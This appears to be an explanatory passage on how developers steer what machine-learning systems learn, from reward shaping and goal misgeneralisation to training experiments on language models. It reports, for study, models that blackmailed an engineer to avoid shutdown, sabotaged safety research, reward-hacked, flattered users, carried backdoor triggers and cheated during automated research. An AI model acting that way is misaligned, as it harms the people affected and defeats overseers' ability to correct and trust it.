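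Another remedy is to test the student during the lessons. A student who has seen the honest example once and predicts 1 for x = 1 must have a λ of 1, while one who predicts 0.5 must have a λ of 3. In the version Zhu and colleagues describe, the answers contain random noise, so the teacher becomes more certain of λ only gradually, over repeated tests. Teachers may also be wrong about the rule itself or about how the student represents the task. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyses how such errors affect the training sets a teacher designs.

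Finding the smallest training set that teaches an exact rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) approach the problem by training one language model (the writer) to write training texts for another (the student). The writer paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and the researchers simulate the student's training on the paraphrases. For each text, they calculate how the student's final score would change if that text counted slightly more, and they reward the writer for the texts that would improve the score most.

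Thrush and colleagues tested how precise this control could be with a target unrelated to language. The student was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the changes to a 21 × 21 block of its parameters had to form a QR code, with each square dark or light depending on whether a parameter rose or fell. Ordinary training on the paraphrases produced the code. They also had the method draw the number 67 in a smaller block. It did so perfectly only on a second attempt with different articles, and only when they simulated all 96 steps of the student's training.

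The method also depended on which optimiser the simulation used. It worked with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, but failed with plain gradient descent, the simple update rule described earlier for the lender, even if the student later trained with Adam. Like Tina, Thrush and colleagues could rehearse the student's training from start to finish. An owner cannot repeatedly rehearse a very large training run, and limits on computing power kept the team's own multi-step simulations to GPT-2.

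People other than the owner can also teach a system this way. An attacker who slips specially designed emails into a spam filter's training data, so that the filter learns to let certain spam through, is solving the same problem as Tina.

### Rewarding progress towards a goal

Changing the objective can also teach a system something its owner did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a reward that comes only at the end gives an untrained system little guidance. For example, a simulated cyclist that starts by wobbling at random may almost never reach its destination. Developers therefore often add bonuses for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded their cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius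 around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a cyclist on a short road with four places and a goal at the end. The cyclist loses 1 point for each move between places and earns 100 for reaching the goal from the last place. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between places, riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. But riding one place forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can earn the most by repeating this detour forever and never reaching the goal.

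The remedy is to take the bonus back when the cyclist retreats. Moving back then costs 1 + 3 = 4 points, and a detour loses 2 points, exactly as it did before there were any bonuses. Riding straight to the goal still earns 106. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

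γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount that the task already applies to rewards one step later.

This leaves the best behaviour unchanged because the bonuses along a route cancel out. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, they add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and s₁ has dropped out. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero as the steps continue, which leaves −Φ(s₀) whatever route the system takes. Every way of behaving from a given starting point gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that other added bonuses can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

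Suppose the lender trains a system on simulated borrowers to decide how to deal with missed payments, and adds a bonus whenever a borrower who has fallen behind catches up. The system could collect this bonus repeatedly by letting the same people fall behind and catch up again. If the lender instead assigns a higher potential to borrowers who are up to date than to those who are behind, the system loses points when a borrower falls behind and gains nothing from repeating the cycle.

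The theorem does not ensure that training finds the best behaviour or that the original reward matches what the owner wants. The lender's penalty for unequal treatment should not take this form, because its purpose is to change which decisions are best. Shaping may not speed up learning much, either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with shaping than with ordinary bonuses, although the results depended much less on the size of the bonus.

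### Arranging a setting for a learner with its own aims

An owner may also need to influence a person or system whose aims it cannot set. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) studies how a designer can influence such an agent by making limited changes to its surroundings. A teacher might give gold stars for checking answers, or a website might make it easier to upload photographs. The agent still makes its own choices, and the designer tries to find a setting in which it will choose what the designer wants. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) applies the idea to agents that act over many steps, using limited rewards to induce a particular behavior.

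The designer often does not know the agent's preferences but can learn them by trial. Suppose the lender wants a borrower to pay by direct debit and offers a discount of $3. If she still pays by cheque, the lender learns that cheques are worth more than $3 to her and can offer more next month. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on how long this kind of search can take. If the agent has one of N possible sets of preferences, the designer can get within κ of the best achievable result in at most

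log₂(R / κ) + N

rounds, where R is the range of possible results and the logarithm is rounded up. With eight possible sets of preferences, results that range from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 5, that is 5 + 8 = 13 rounds.

The guarantee assumes that the agent decides in a fixed way that the designer knows, and that the agent does not consider how its choices will affect later changes. A borrower who refused $3 in the hope of being offered $10 would break the last assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a forward-looking agent might try to influence the designer in this way. A learned system that could anticipate its own further training would raise the same problem.

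Training also breaks the first assumption, since its purpose is to change how a system decides. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* considers a teacher who changes how the environment responds to a learner's actions, much as stabilisers change how a bicycle responds to a child, so that the learner comes to follow a chosen policy. The teacher has to balance the size of the changes against how closely the learner's behaviour matches the target. The behaviour may also fail once the changes are removed, as when a child who rides confidently with stabilisers falls off without them.

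### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agents became good at reaching it, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

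The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The problem was in the training levels, because running to the right earned the full reward on all of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that when two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent tends to learn the easier one. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour.

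Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it and run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and agents trained on these levels collected coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. The right amount of variety therefore depends on the task, and an owner may have to find it by experiment.

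A few exceptions may not change what an agent learns if training aims only at a high average score. Suppose 1 level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, and an agent that always runs right misses the coin there. The agent still averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training that stops just short of the best possible average could leave its behavior unchanged.

Programs that generate training levels automatically can look for the exceptions by estimating regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 10 on the exceptional ones. A program that searches for high regret will therefore produce more and more levels with the coin in unusual places, until the agent learns to collect it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn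 the wrong goal when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the solution that the proof requires.

The proof is good news for owners, but they still need foresight. If a program can generate only levels with the coin at the end, an agent that always runs right never incurs any regret. Similarly, the lender's simulation has to be able to produce a reliable borrower in a town where most people default, and someone at the lender has to think to include that possibility.

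### Equal scores, different behaviour

The CoinRun agents behaved the same way across several training runs with different random starting values, so an owner who had seen one go wrong could have predicted how the others would behave. In other cases, what a system learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data of the kind used in training. Such systems can behave very differently from one another in use.

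A small version of the lender's system shows how this happens. Suppose the loan records have two yes-or-no columns, one for whether a borrower had missed a payment before and one for whether they live in the town where the factory closed. By bad luck, every past borrower from the town had missed a payment and nobody else had. The system estimates the chance of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)),

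where x₁ is 1 for a missed payment, x₂ is 1 for living in the town, and both are otherwise 0. The weights are w₁ and w₂, and b sets the estimate for people with neither.

As before, each training step changes a weight in proportion to its x. Since x₁ and x₂ are the same for every past borrower, the two weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Suppose w₁ starts at 0.5 and w₂ at −0.5 in run A, and the other way round in run B. If training brings their sum to 2 and b to −3.5, run A ends with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and run B with 0.5 and 1.5.

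| Applicant | Estimate in run A | Estimate in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, lives in the town | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Neither | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Baker in the town who never missed a payment | 4.7% | 11.9% |

With a cut-off of 6 per cent, the lender approves the baker if it uses the system from run A and refuses her if it uses the one from run B. The two systems give the same results on every past loan, so no test on those loans could tell them apart.

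The lender could remove the randomness by adding a small penalty on large weights, as ridge regression does. The weights would then be equal, at about 1 each, and every run would put the baker's chance of default at about 7.6 per cent. The system would be more predictable, but it would still refuse her every time. For the system to base its decision on her own record, the lender would need data on people from the town who had never missed a payment, or some other way of specifying which column mattered.

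D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example of such a conflict is a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the doctors' judgment, so a system had to use them to get the best score. Retraining would probably produce the same fault. When a process is underspecified, retraining may instead produce a better system with the same score.

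To find out how common this is, they trained several versions of systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting patients' health, varying only details such as the random starting values. The versions scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests designed to check particular behaviour. They found signs of underspecification in every application. Some stress tests compare groups of people, others use data from a different source, and others change one detail of a case, as when the lender changes only the postcode. The lender's 20 runs with the fairness penalty fit this pattern, since they differed more on new applicants than on familiar ones.

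Those systems predate today's large language models, but recent work finds that chance still matters, to a degree that varies with the model and the behaviour. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models first grew more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models slowly grew more alike again, and did so faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. If this holds more widely, an owner should expect the least consistency between training runs in unusual cases.

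Models seem to learn grammar fairly consistently across random seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, using a score from 0 to 1. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.061 on average, though by 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations. Other behaviour varies much more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on three models trained with the same recipe to reason in Greek. All three did so consistently, but the share of cases in which a model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Someone who checked only the language would have concluded that the recipe gave complete control.

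### Choosing between rules that fit the data

Owners may be able to influence which of several equally accurate rules a system learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small networks to judge sequences of brackets. One rule checks that every bracket closes properly, and another checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The sequence ")(" passes the second check but not the first. Both rules gave perfect results on the training data, and networks learned different rules in different training runs.

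Wang and Murfet changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule by changing how often certain sequences appeared in training. According to the theory behind their method, among rules with equal losses, training favours those with a lower local learning coefficient, meaning that more of the nearby parameter settings work equally well. If one rule's coefficient is lower by d, the theory predicts that it will be more likely by a factor of roughly nᵈ after n examples. A difference of 0.5 would therefore make it about 100 times as likely after 10,000 examples. They estimated how each sequence affected both rules' coefficients and gave more weight to sequences that would make the unwanted rule less likely.

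This is machine teaching for a learner whose preferences the teacher has measured. For small changes, the calculation is

change in data = χ⁺ × desired change in the network,

where χ is a table of how strongly each feature of the network responds to each kind of example, and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to running the table backwards. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the same approach sped up or delayed the growth of a circuit that continues repeated patterns in a text.

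The calculation also shows that re-weighting cannot change a feature that none of the available examples affects. Similarly, no re-weighting of the lender's past loans could separate missed payments from living in the town. The theory describes an idealised learner, and Wang and Murfet treat its match with ordinary training as a hypothesis that their results support. They also knew in advance which two rules their networks might learn, whereas the lender would have to work out what rules its system might be using to judge bakers before it could favour one of them.

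## Experiments on steering a model's behaviour through training

Wang and Murfet knew which two rules their small networks might learn, but nobody can list everything that a large language model might learn. Developers first train these models to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then train them further to act as assistants. Many now also work as agents, sending emails, running programs and taking other steps without asking a person each time. Since 2025, researchers have often changed one part of this later training and measured how the model's behaviour changed. An owner can claim control if the intended behaviour becomes common, would have been rarer without the training, and also appears in situations that the training left out.

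### Teaching a model why

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested models from several developers on fictional dilemmas in which misconduct would help the model reach its goal. Some models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop Anthropic's Claude models from doing such things. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

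The researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers under instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in these answers, but it explained its values at more length. The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

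A dataset that looked much less like the test worked even better. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. For example, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. The model talks through the risks and leaves the decision to the people who run the grid. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training and gives the amount of data in tokens (words or parts of words).

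| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct with reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of trials, so the changes from that baseline are more informative than the final rates. Training on examples of good conduct prevented misbehaviour in about 7 trials in 100, while training on advice prevented it in about 21 with a tenth of the data.

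Much of this depended on a rewriting step. A model drafted each answer containing the advice, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Another company that trained on advice without this step could benefit very little.

Training on the advice and training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas both brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, so the two resulting models looked the same on the test. On a broader automated assessment of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct in such audits. Similarly, the lender's runs A and B agreed on every past loan but disagreed about the baker. The owner also loses a useful warning by training on the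 test, because the score improves while the wider fault remains.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Their results only partly support this. Adding reasons made a large difference on the test, but the largest set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasons, and its effects generalised less. Something else about the advice must have helped, perhaps its variety or its close connection to the constitution.

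They also tried putting the constitution into training directly. They suspected that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma falls back on what it has read about AI, including science fiction. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI had a name other than Claude. So before teaching a model to chat, they trained it on invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, which is impressive given that the stories were not about blackmail, but the model still resorted to it in almost one trial in five.

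An owner also needs the effect to survive later training. In a smaller model, the effect survived a round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and behaviour improved further. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

Variety in the training data helped here, as it did with the coins in CoinRun. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations, the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

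Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that safety work increasingly requires, among other things, anticipating the effects of training.

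The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets and reported which ones worked, so an owner cannot infer from their best results how often a new dataset will generalise. Given time and a test kept separate from the training, they could reliably find good training data, but they could not reliably predict which data would be good.

Everything then depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods, misbehaved in none of the trials, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is no guarantee of safety elsewhere. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no misconduct. A model that misbehaved 1 per cent of the time would get through them all with a probability of

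0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent in scenarios of that kind. A million more trials would give a much lower limit for the same scenarios, but they would reveal nothing about a scenario that nobody had thought of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example. Its training included dilemmas like the test and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Models may also behave differently when they recognise training or a test for what it is, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on research into this awareness in a Claude model.

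### Automating the search

Owners may want to automate the search for good training data if it takes many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each agent one fault to reduce in another model. The ten faults included deception, flattery and compliance with users who try to talk a model out of its rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour, tested it and tried again.

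The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. If a model deceived people in 40 cases out of 100, a method that closed 85 per cent of the gap would leave 6 cases. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap for deception, and that the figures for the ten faults ranged from 26 to 96 per cent. At the bottom of that range, the 40 cases would fall only to about 30. An owner would come close to controlling some of these faults but have only a modest influence over others.

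Six experienced human researchers closed an average of only 20 per cent of the gap for deception, but they could not revise their methods after seeing the results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that repeated attempts help. The agents were doing on a larger scale what the lender planned to do by training five systems and releasing one that passes.

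Choosing the best of 150 attempts makes the winner look better than it is, because some of its score will be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. The methods still worked, which is better evidence about new cases than a high score on the original tests.

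In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before it had been through most of Anthropic's own alignment training. Within 60 hours, they found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Small, well-chosen datasets can therefore have large effects on very capable models too.

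All these tests were for known faults that people could already measure. Anthropic notes that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the team did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The owner of such a search must also control the agents that carry it out. A monitoring model found 39 attempts to cheat in about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' research.

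### Side effects of narrow training

Training can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

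Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The effect also did not appear when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The two insecure datasets differed in their requests, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have found security flaws in both and could not have predicted which one would cause trouble. Insecure code is a reasonable answer to a security student who asked for it, but it looks like sabotage when the user expected working software.

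In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a later model, GPT-4.1. They also found it with data that contained nothing harmful, so an owner screening for dangerous content would have passed all of it. When they trained the model to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A model trained to express popular tastes did not.

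Whoever trained such a model controlled the kind of code it wrote or the tastes it expressed, but also unintentionally influenced much else. Unlike the trumpeter who wakes the neighbours at midnight, they could not have guessed what would happen. Once the effect is known, an owner can test for it, but the result with recorder solos suggests that the next side effect may come from data that looks just as harmless.

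A badly built training environment can have similar results. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Safety training on ordinary chats then made it behave well in chats, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

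An owner who tested only the chats would have believed that the repair had worked. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had likewise consisted of chats without tool use, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. In both cases, good behaviour that was reliable in settings resembling the training became unreliable in a setting that was new to the model but ordinary for its users.

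MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less in other ways. As with the educational code, a few words of context changed what the model learned from the same behaviour.

### Changing what the same answers teach

Tan and colleagues turned this into a general technique, which they call inoculation prompting. The owner gives each training example a short instruction to show the unwanted trait, leaves the answers unchanged, and drops the instruction when the model goes into use.

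The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them on ordinary questions unrelated to maths. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish on ordinary questions, but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, the model almost never wrote in capitals, but still often used Spanish. In another version, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

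The lender could use this technique if it trained a language model on its officers' letters to applicants and the letters were accurate but rude. It would put "You write rude letters" before each training example and leave that out when the model wrote to customers. This might also weaken the model's learning of other traits. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capital letters. Tan and colleagues could not explain why, and it did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

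The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same sentence worked for the data on reward hacking and on unusual tastes. To test whether any added text would work as well, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo instruction that also discussed writing code for users but did not mention errors. It had no protective effect, so the protection depended on the instruction's meaning.

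Their explanation is that training changes a model more when the model was unlikely to give the training answers itself. After an instruction to speak Spanish, a model is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on Spanish answers does little to make it use Spanish everywhere. This would also explain why the educational requests prevented misalignment. In one of Kutasov's experiments, the team put an instruction to stop at nothing before answers that showed excellent conduct, and this reduced misconduct more. That result fits the explanation, because good behaviour is less likely after such an instruction and training on it therefore changes the model more.

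Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of the process. A simplified version assumes that the training answers always show the trait and that the model learns to match them completely while the instruction is present. Then

trait after training = a + k × (1 − b),

where a is how often the model showed the trait beforehand without the instruction, b is how often it showed it beforehand with the instruction, and k is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone.

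Suppose the training answers are both correct and flattering, and the lender wants the model to learn only correctness. Before training, the model flatters people 10 per cent of the time and answers correctly 40 per cent of the time. A strong instruction to flatter raises flattery to 90 per cent and a weak one raises it to 20 per cent, while neither affects correctness. Without an instruction, training would bring both traits to 100 per cent.

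| Share carried over | Flattery after strong instruction | Flattery after weak instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | 18% | 74% | 88% |
| k = 0.3 | 13% | 34% | 58% |

The lender does best with a strong instruction and a high k. A low k limits flattery even when the instruction is weak, but the model then loses much of what it should have learned once the instruction is removed. Wichers and colleagues therefore keep their instructions as simple as possible, to help the wanted trait persist without them. They also found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted trait before training led to less of it afterwards, as the formula predicts.

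This is useful because an owner can measure b before any training. The technique may run into difficulty, however, if the instruction doesn't bring out the bad behaviour at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that this often happened in its experiments on emergent misalignment, perhaps because a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten versions of one instruction and kept the most effective, which told the model to play a villainous adviser. Small differences in wording can matter a good deal. Tan and colleagues found that instructions that mentioned malice removed almost all the misalignment from insecure code, while those that mentioned only evil removed somewhat less.

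The owner does not always need to know exactly what is wrong with the data. Tan and colleagues imitated an attacker by mixing 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code and putting a marker in the requests for insecure code. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers when a request contained the marker and behaved well otherwise. They largely prevented this by adding an instruction to every training example that the assistant was evil only when a request contained an unusual marker. The instruction did not say what the marker was, but instructions that did not mention a marker at all were much less effective. The owner therefore still has to suspect the right kind of problem, just as the elevator manufacturer had to foresee that someone would be waiting on an inconvenient floor.

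An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait. The models still gave a misaligned answer very occasionally, and certain later instructions about writing code could bring the misalignment back, even though they contained no request for it. The owner has a great deal of control as measured by average behaviour on ordinary questions, but less when a customer happens to write the wrong kind of instruction. An owner who lets customers write their own instructions should therefore count such cases in the test. Tan and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on fixed examples, but the result from MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, at least for cheating.

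### What the owner can see in the data

In the experiments described so far, a careful reader of the full training data could have seen the insecure code or the odd tastes. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. They made a model favour owls and had it produce plain sequences of numbers. Another copy of the original model, trained on these numbers, came to favour owls as well. The researchers found that harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after they had filtered the data.

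The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point. An owner who cannot detect a trait by reading the data may therefore avoid it by knowing where the data came from. If the lender buys artificial customer conversations to train its system, it should ask which model wrote them and whether its own system shares a starting point with that model. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation reduces this transmission, but the owner has to name the trait, and reading the data gives them no reason to suspect it.

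Measuring the model's internal activity may help an owner to notice such a problem in advance. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, works with traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. To find the direction that corresponds to flattery, the researchers record the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it gives flattering answers and while it gives plain ones. The direction v is the difference between the two averages:

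v = average activity with flattery − average activity without it.

They then run the proposed training answers through the model and compare them with the answers it would have given by itself. They predict that training will make the model more flattering if the training answers lie further along v, and that a larger gap will produce a larger shift. In experiments on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, these predictions matched the later changes well.

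The forecast covers only changes along the direction. Suppose the activity consists of just two numbers, which average (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it. The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0), so only the first number affects the forecast. If the model's own answers average (1.5, 0) and the training answers average (2.5, 4), the training answers are 1 unit further along the direction, and the forecast is for more flattery. They also differ by 4 units in the second number, which could mean a bigger change in some other trait, but nobody will notice unless they have worked out a direction for that trait.

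Forecasts like this give owners more control by letting them drop or replace data before it does harm. Researchers have also used the directions during training to keep a trait from growing. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) examines how such defences, including inoculation, protect a model. For inoculation against malice, it uses a set of three instructions from the persona vectors project and draws one at random for each training example.

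An owner can also keep unwanted material out of the data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the initial training text, then trained models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted a great deal of later fine-tuning on the missing material. This is a harder test than the lender's held-out loans, because someone was trying to undo the owner's work.

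Filtering has a clear advantage over inoculation in this respect, because an instruction cannot bring back what a model never learned. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when a request contained it. An owner who lets the model search the web therefore has less control over what it can help people do than over what it knows.

Filtering also works best for knowledge that comes from recognisable documents. A filter can find an article about a virus, but it would have let through Cloud's numbers and the opinions about recorder solos. Filtering is also hard to reverse, because a laboratory that needs the missing biology for legitimate research cannot get it from the same model without further training. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* described an alternative that confines knowledge with both good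 and harmful uses to separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. Doing so is much closer to lowering the lender's cut-off than to retraining its system, but the developer has to decide which knowledge to separate before training begins.

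## Correcting a system by monitoring and retraining it

An owner who can notice and correct faults later does not have to foresee them all before training begins. A heater on a timer runs without such correction. Someone works out that six hours of heating a day will keep a house at 20 degrees and sets the timer. In a cold week the house gets colder, but the heater still stops after six hours. Engineers call this open-loop control, which means setting conditions once and leaving them. A thermostat provides closed-loop control, or feedback. It measures the temperature and switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Whoever installs it does not need to know the weather, how well the walls hold heat or whether anyone will open a window.

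Feedback can therefore give an owner control even when the first attempt is unreliable, because control depends on how often the whole plan succeeds, including corrections. But feedback needs a measure of the right thing, a correction that works, and enough time for the correction to take effect before the harm happens. A thermostat beside the oven leaves the bedrooms cold because it measures the wrong temperature. If the heater is too weak, the thermostat detects the cold but cannot correct it. If the pipes freeze in an hour and the house takes three hours to warm up, the heat comes too late.

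The lender can take a long time to find a fault, because many borrowers default only a year or more after they get a loan. Suppose it receives 3,000 applications a month and a fault makes it wrongly refuse 2 per cent of them. It will have wrongly refused 60 people if it finds the fault after a month, and 720 if it finds it after a year.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each response on several reward signals, whose weights help determine how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

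OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. For example, if an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9, then putting enough weight on approval gives the flattering answer the higher total.

| Weight on users' approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
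|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each move 20 per cent of the weight to users' approval are harmless separately, but together they produce a net reward for flattery. A developer who tested each change alone would find nothing wrong.

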